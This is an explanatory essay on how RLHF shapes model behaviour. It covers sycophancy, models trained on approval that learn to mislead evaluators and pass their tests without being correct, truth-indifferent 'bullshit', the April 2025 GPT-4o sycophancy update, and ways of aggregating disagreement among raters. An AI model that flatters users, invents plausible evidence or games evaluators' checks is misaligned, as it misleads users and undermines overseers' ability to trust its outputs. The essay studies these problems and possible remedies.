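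The same reward model can reduce sycophancy under weak optimization and increase it under strong optimization, even if it gives corrections a higher average reward than agreeing answers. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, has a reward of 1. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.1. If the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time, training with β = 1 lowers this to 15%. With β = 0.1, which means stronger optimization, training makes the persuasive answers so much more likely that the model ends up agreeing 79% of the time.

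When optimization is weak, the average reward is enough to predict the direction in which the model's behavior changes. Shapira and colleagues show that this direction depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement to correction, averaged over pairs of answers that contain one of each. Raters can have this bias without favoring one side of a debate. They could favor agreement both with users who think a policy is good and with users who think it is bad, so a dataset with equal numbers of both would still train the reward model to favor agreement.

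To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which generates several ordinary answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. Sycophancy can therefore increase on some questions while the average across all questions improves.

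Sharma and colleagues had already found similarly mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

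Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the belief the prompt expresses. They did not test this. If they are right, data from real users carries a greater risk of sycophancy than data from labelers who rate answers to other people's prompts, even though users know better what they meant.

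### Models that became more convincing

Overconfidence and agreement would matter less if people could still spot the errors afterward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

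The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before / after | Wrong outputs approved, before / after |
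|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the outputs more correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical. Afterward, it supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible statistics. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%.

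Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in this experiment. In the programming task, for example, the software truncated about 35% of the prompts. A model that gets only part of a problem has little chance of learning to solve it, but it can still learn to produce something that looks right. When the critics fixed the bugs and reran the reading task with the general reward model and a newer Llama, RLHF greatly improved the model's actual accuracy. They did not rerun the other two setups, and they do not dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

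The evaluators really did make more mistakes, so Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers harder to catch. But the critique undermines their claim that standard RLHF does this. Together, the two results are better read as evidence that a model becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate when it has no way to get the answer right.

### Indifference to the truth

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues returned to the shopping assistants they had trained for customers' immediate satisfaction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to contradict it.

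The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters said the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
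| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To separate indifference from confusion, Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it assigned to each statement as an estimate of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and what the model claims. An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both have an index near 0. A model whose claims are unrelated to these probabilities has an index near 1.

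The researchers conclude that RLHF mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. This conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs, which is a rough measure. The training was also extreme, because immediate satisfaction was the only reward. Commercial developers combine several rewards, including some for accuracy, but they risk letting one gradually outweigh the others.

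### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company released an update over two days, starting Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

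In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened in general.

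This explanation is plausible because users rate answers to their own prompts, usually before they know whether the advice was good. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the shift that data caused.

Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

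The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured approval in the moment. If training makes a model better at winning that approval, the test will make it look like an improvement. The testers' doubts were the only evidence from a different source.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and change how it uses feedback to favor long-term satisfaction. Users would also get to choose among several personalities. This would give them more control but would not by itself prevent sycophancy, because some people may choose a flattering one.

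Lawsuits against OpenAI have since alleged that ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions.

### How chatbots score on sycophancy

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most in Llama 2 and least in GPT-4.

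*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which users stated a belief, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The two tests differ too much to show whether sycophancy increased between them. Developers have since replaced the models in both, so neither figure applies to the leading chatbots of late 2026.

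A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. A chatbot that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test that asks "Are you sure?", but it would be useless to someone who had spotted a real mistake. Tests can detect this problem if they include users who are right, as Fein and colleagues' test of reward models does.

### Better raters and corrected rewards

Human feedback can also make models more truthful, and these findings don't show that it makes them less truthful overall. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to rely on a supplied text, and people strongly preferred its answers. Raters reward accuracy when they can recognize it, and in Shapira and colleagues' test, the correction received the higher reward on most prompts. A developer who stopped using human feedback would lose these benefits, and the model would still have any sycophancy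 that came from earlier training.

Improving the raters is the most direct remedy. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or carefully combining several people's judgments. Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if working conditions affect all the raters in the same way, checking whether they agree will not reveal the bias.

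Developers can also give raters an AI assistant that points out flaws in an answer, writes tests for a program, or argues against another model while the rater judges the debate. This can help because a rater who sees a flaw is less likely to reward the answer. But Wen and colleagues observe that most research on these methods had not tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that unaided raters miss. The assistant may also make the same errors as the model it is criticizing, or argue persuasively against a correct answer.

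Another approach is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x,y) − λA(x,y)

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. They prove that, with the right λ, the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that keeps it from agreeing with such beliefs more often than it did before training. They did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Using it requires knowing which beliefs are false. In the hat example, the developer would need a system that recognizes the myth about body heat, and a labeler with access to that system might not have chosen the wrong answer.

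Shapira and colleagues also think their results support replacing human judgments with written rules or AI feedback, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In that study, Google's Gemma was told to choose between answers according to Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward to Gemma's choices, using a list of explicit criteria that included sycophancy. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, so Gemma had favored it despite its instructions.

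But because sycophancy was a separate item in the formula, the researchers could see the problem and change its weight to a penalty. In all three language models they trained, this reduced how much the model's feedback on a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement also held for kinds of text not in the training data. An ordinary reward model produces only a total score, so a developer would first have to suspect sycophancy and test for it, which OpenAI had not done before releasing the GPT-4o update.

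## What is lost when raters disagree

Better-trained raters would make fewer mistakes, but they would still disagree. In the earlier example, a user has a job offer in another city and elderly parents at home. Suppose most raters pick the answer that advises going, and four pick the one that advises staying. The first of the four misread the question. The second took "a better job" to mean better pay, while most raters assumed it meant more interesting work. The third knows that employers in that city are laying people off. The fourth thinks that a duty to one's parents outweighs a career.

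These four votes look identical in the dataset, but they call for different remedies. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out with more raters. A clarifying question would settle what the job offers. Everyone, including the user, should hear about the layoffs. None of this would change the fourth rater's mind. A developer who treats all four votes as noise discards a useful fact and a moral view along with the mistake.

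### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair. MultiPref has four raters for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Leaving out pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, they found that raters made opposing choices in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The table shows how often the main causes occurred in these pairs, and a pair can have more than one.

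| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals of different kinds | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they labeled small samples by hand, and their labels matched only moderately well (just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. A rater who chose in a hurry can look like one who prefers short answers, and having the same person judge a pair twice would help tell them apart. Still, most everyday disagreement seems to be about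 length and layout, and conflicts of values are more likely to appear in the pairs with refusals.

A reward model could reflect disagreement over a pair of answers by giving both similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap identifies the pairs that divide people, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every vote instead of the majority choice. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. With only a few votes per pair, a model has to use other pairs to estimate how people split, and its estimates are poor.

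Language models that act as judges have the same problem. One picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the judge always favored complying. A model would therefore lose points on WildBench if its developer's policy were to refuse whenever some people see a danger.

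### How a reward model counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is or what they know. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative, added up over the alternatives.

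Suppose raters now see three answers to the question about the job. A advises going, B gives the reasons for each choice, and C advises staying. The ranking is A, B, C for 55% of raters and B, C, A for the other 45%.

| | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B: explain both | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C: stay | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

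A beats each rival with 55% of the vote, but the reward model ranks B first. When I fit the formula to these votes, B's reward is 0.53 above A's, which implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although only 45% do. No set of three rewards can match all the votes, so the fit is only the closest match. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each of the three, after training it will give B 55% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

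The result depends heavily on which answers the raters see. Without C, the reward model would put A ahead of B by 0.2, so including C changes which advice users get, even though nobody ranks it first. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores of the others. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this matters for chatbots, which often produce several versions of the same answer.

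Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A then comes first, and its 55% majorities count the same as unanimous votes.

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% who favor A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.10. A paid labeler has little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

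The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that even a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another when *every* rater prefers the second.

### When the compromise is a good one

For the question about the job, B is a sensible winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last, and a user who reads B can still decide either way. Borda generally ranks answers that most people find acceptable above those that a narrow majority loves. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic objection that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

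The same votes can also produce a bad compromise. Suppose a user asks whether astronauts walked on the Moon. Answer A says yes, B says that nobody can be sure, and C says the landings were fake. If 55% of raters rank these A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the reward model again puts B first, and the chatbot learns to express doubt about a well-documented event. Nothing in the votes distinguishes this case from the one about the job. B's score also hides the disagreement, because an answer that everyone likes moderately can get the same score as one that some people love and others dislike.

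### How much people care

A comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company uses its customers' feedback to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

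Suppose that 80 of 100 students are wealthy and each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20 gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 920 points, but the students vote against it 80 to 20. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that mentioned the grant half the time before training would mention it about once in a million answers afterward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from one split between two strong, opposing preferences, though two comparisons per person can under certain assumptions. The time a rater takes to decide may also give some information about how strong a preference is.

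Developers could ask for ratings instead, but raters can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. If the first rates it 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wanted. The median stays at 6, so exaggerating doesn't help. But using the median also means ignoring strong preferences, and would leave the Pell Grant out again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the opposite extreme, serving whoever has the most intense preferences, could be dangerous.

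### Choosing a voting rule openly

Training already applies a voting rule, so Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose that rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a stated rule combines the rankings before the reward model is trained. In another, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate an answer, and the developer combines the predictions for a representative population.

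Social choice theory doesn't settle which rule to use. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which each option wins under a different well-known rule. An explicit rule at least lets people see and dispute the choice. But it takes more labor, because a jury has to judge what one labeler judges now. Predicted ratings may also misrepresent the people they stand for.

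Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose answers do as well as possible in comparisons against any other model's answers, instead of relying on a single score. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the trained model gives each of them some of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use one anonymous comparison per person, Nash learning has essentially the best guarantee against large losses of average benefit. In the job example, however, the advice to go beats every other answer. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning would always give that advice, although 45% of raters like it least.

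### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model for whichever group of raters it currently serves worst. The method first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each reward model to its group, and repeating until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

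When raters disagree, a single reward model can predict the minority's preferences poorly. When two groups of simulated raters were equally large, one model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Compared with the original model, the chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, while the MaxMin chatbot won 57.5% and 60%. These results come from only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the comparisons. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, but a single review can be both. Neither experiment shows how the method would work for groups of real people whose wishes can't be reconciled.

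The worst-off group is also hard to define. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards could change which group the method protects without changing anyone's predicted choices. Someone has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and a small group with harmful preferences would get the same protection as any other. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way to combine preferences after training, says that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations.

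### Scores that show disagreement

Another approach keeps one reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harm.

The researchers collected jailbreak prompts, which people design to get past a model's safety training, and paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time. The rate was 52% with only helpfulness data and 25% with both. They then trained a distributional model, which gives each answer a range of scores, on both kinds of data. Using a score near the bottom of that range, which penalizes answers that do badly by either standard, cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness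 fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on using the low score, because the same model's average scores favored the harmful response 32% of the time. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on individual raters' judgments. Their best versions scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2 at identifying divided pairs, clearly better than the ordinary models, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Many divided pairs would still go unnoticed, and developers also have to decide what to do with the pairs that are found. Always choosing the cautious score would penalize any contested answer, including a plain statement that the Moon landings happened.

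### Models that express more than one view

All these methods are meant to produce better scores for the answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) instead describes three possibilities for what a model should do when people reasonably disagree.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | With the job question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable views | Explains both choices | False balance |
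| Distributional | Gives each view as often as a population holds it | Advises some users to go and others to stay | Repeats harmful views in proportion to their support |
| Steerable | Adopts a requested perspective | Answers from the user's own values | Stereotypes groups or reinforces what users already think |

Each of these requires a decision that can't be derived from the votes. An Overton model needs a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views, a distributional model needs a population to match, and a steerable model needs limits on what users can request. The three can also conflict, since a model that always presents every view won't reproduce how often people hold each one.

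Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually reduces models' distributional pluralism, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches that of a population. On questions from international surveys, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, where 0 is a perfect match. This matters most for uses such as simulating a survey.

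*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers typically include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train one small model explicitly to cover several views. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarize their answers.

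Steering is harder to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could follow an organization's way of making decisions. In one domain, the models' final decisions were similarly accurate, but their processes differed greatly in how well they matched the organization's. A model can therefore seem to have adopted someone's values when it reaches the same decisions for other reasons, and those reasons may lead it to a wrong decision in another case.

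### Preferences as evidence about norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the target of training at all. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences vary with the situation and over time. A labeler's choice is also usually a judgment of how well an answer meets a standard, such as being a good summary or avoiding harm, rather than a report of what the labeler wants. On this view, the standard is the real target, and comparisons are only evidence of what it requires.

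Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Although this is good evidence that they would enjoy it, it does little to show that a developer should build it, because the survey leaves out the people who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't recognize an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will label it harmless. The people it targets are more likely to recognize it, so their judgments may deserve more weight even when they are outvoted.

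Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an assistant to meet the norms of its role. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It recognizes that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best, and respects the interests of others.

The raters' rankings are identical in the two cases, but these norms can distinguish them, and B is right in one and wrong in the other. An assistant that respects the user's autonomy should explain both sides of the decision about the job, because the choice depends on what the user values. It must also say that astronauts walked on the Moon, because the user needs accurate information to make informed decisions.

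Someone still has to choose the norms, and people disagree about those too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. They expect this to be more practical than maximizing everyone's combined preferences, because people with different values can often agree on rules that benefit them all. But people with more power have an advantage in negotiations, and the companies that build the models start with most of the power.

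### Constitutions and specifications

Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec put part of this proposal into practice. For example, raters would probably disagree about the Spec's rule on the tobacco company's business plan, and a reward model would turn their votes into a score that nobody could examine. The Spec states the decision in words, so a critic can object to that rule.

Writing a constitution doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who contributes to it. Halpern and colleagues argue that the same problem recurs with principles, because the drafters have to combine people's views about them and someone has to use judgment when principles conflict. They cite *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 project that used public input to align a model, as an example of combining views about principles. But a company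 that invites the public to contribute still decides whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

Written rules also need interpretation. Gemma, for example, misapplied Claude's constitution when it favored sycophantic answers. Human raters can also disagree about what a rule means where it is vague. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a method that could make such disagreements easier to see. Raters would say how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list, and the developer would train a separate score for each principle before combining them. This would separate disagreement about whether an answer respects autonomy from disagreement about how much autonomy should count.

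A document is easier to revise than a large collection of comparisons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that preference data captures people's judgments at one moment, while users and the world keep changing. A company can rewrite a rule in an afternoon, but it must retrain the model or add the new rule to the model's instructions before the change takes effect.

Writing rules for a whole class of questions also means that people can agree on a rule even when they rank answers differently. The 55% who would advise the user to go and the 45% who would rank that advice last might all accept a rule that an assistant should explain both options and leave the decision to the user. A developer would have to ask them about the rule to find out, because their rankings of three answers show only which answer they prefer in one case.
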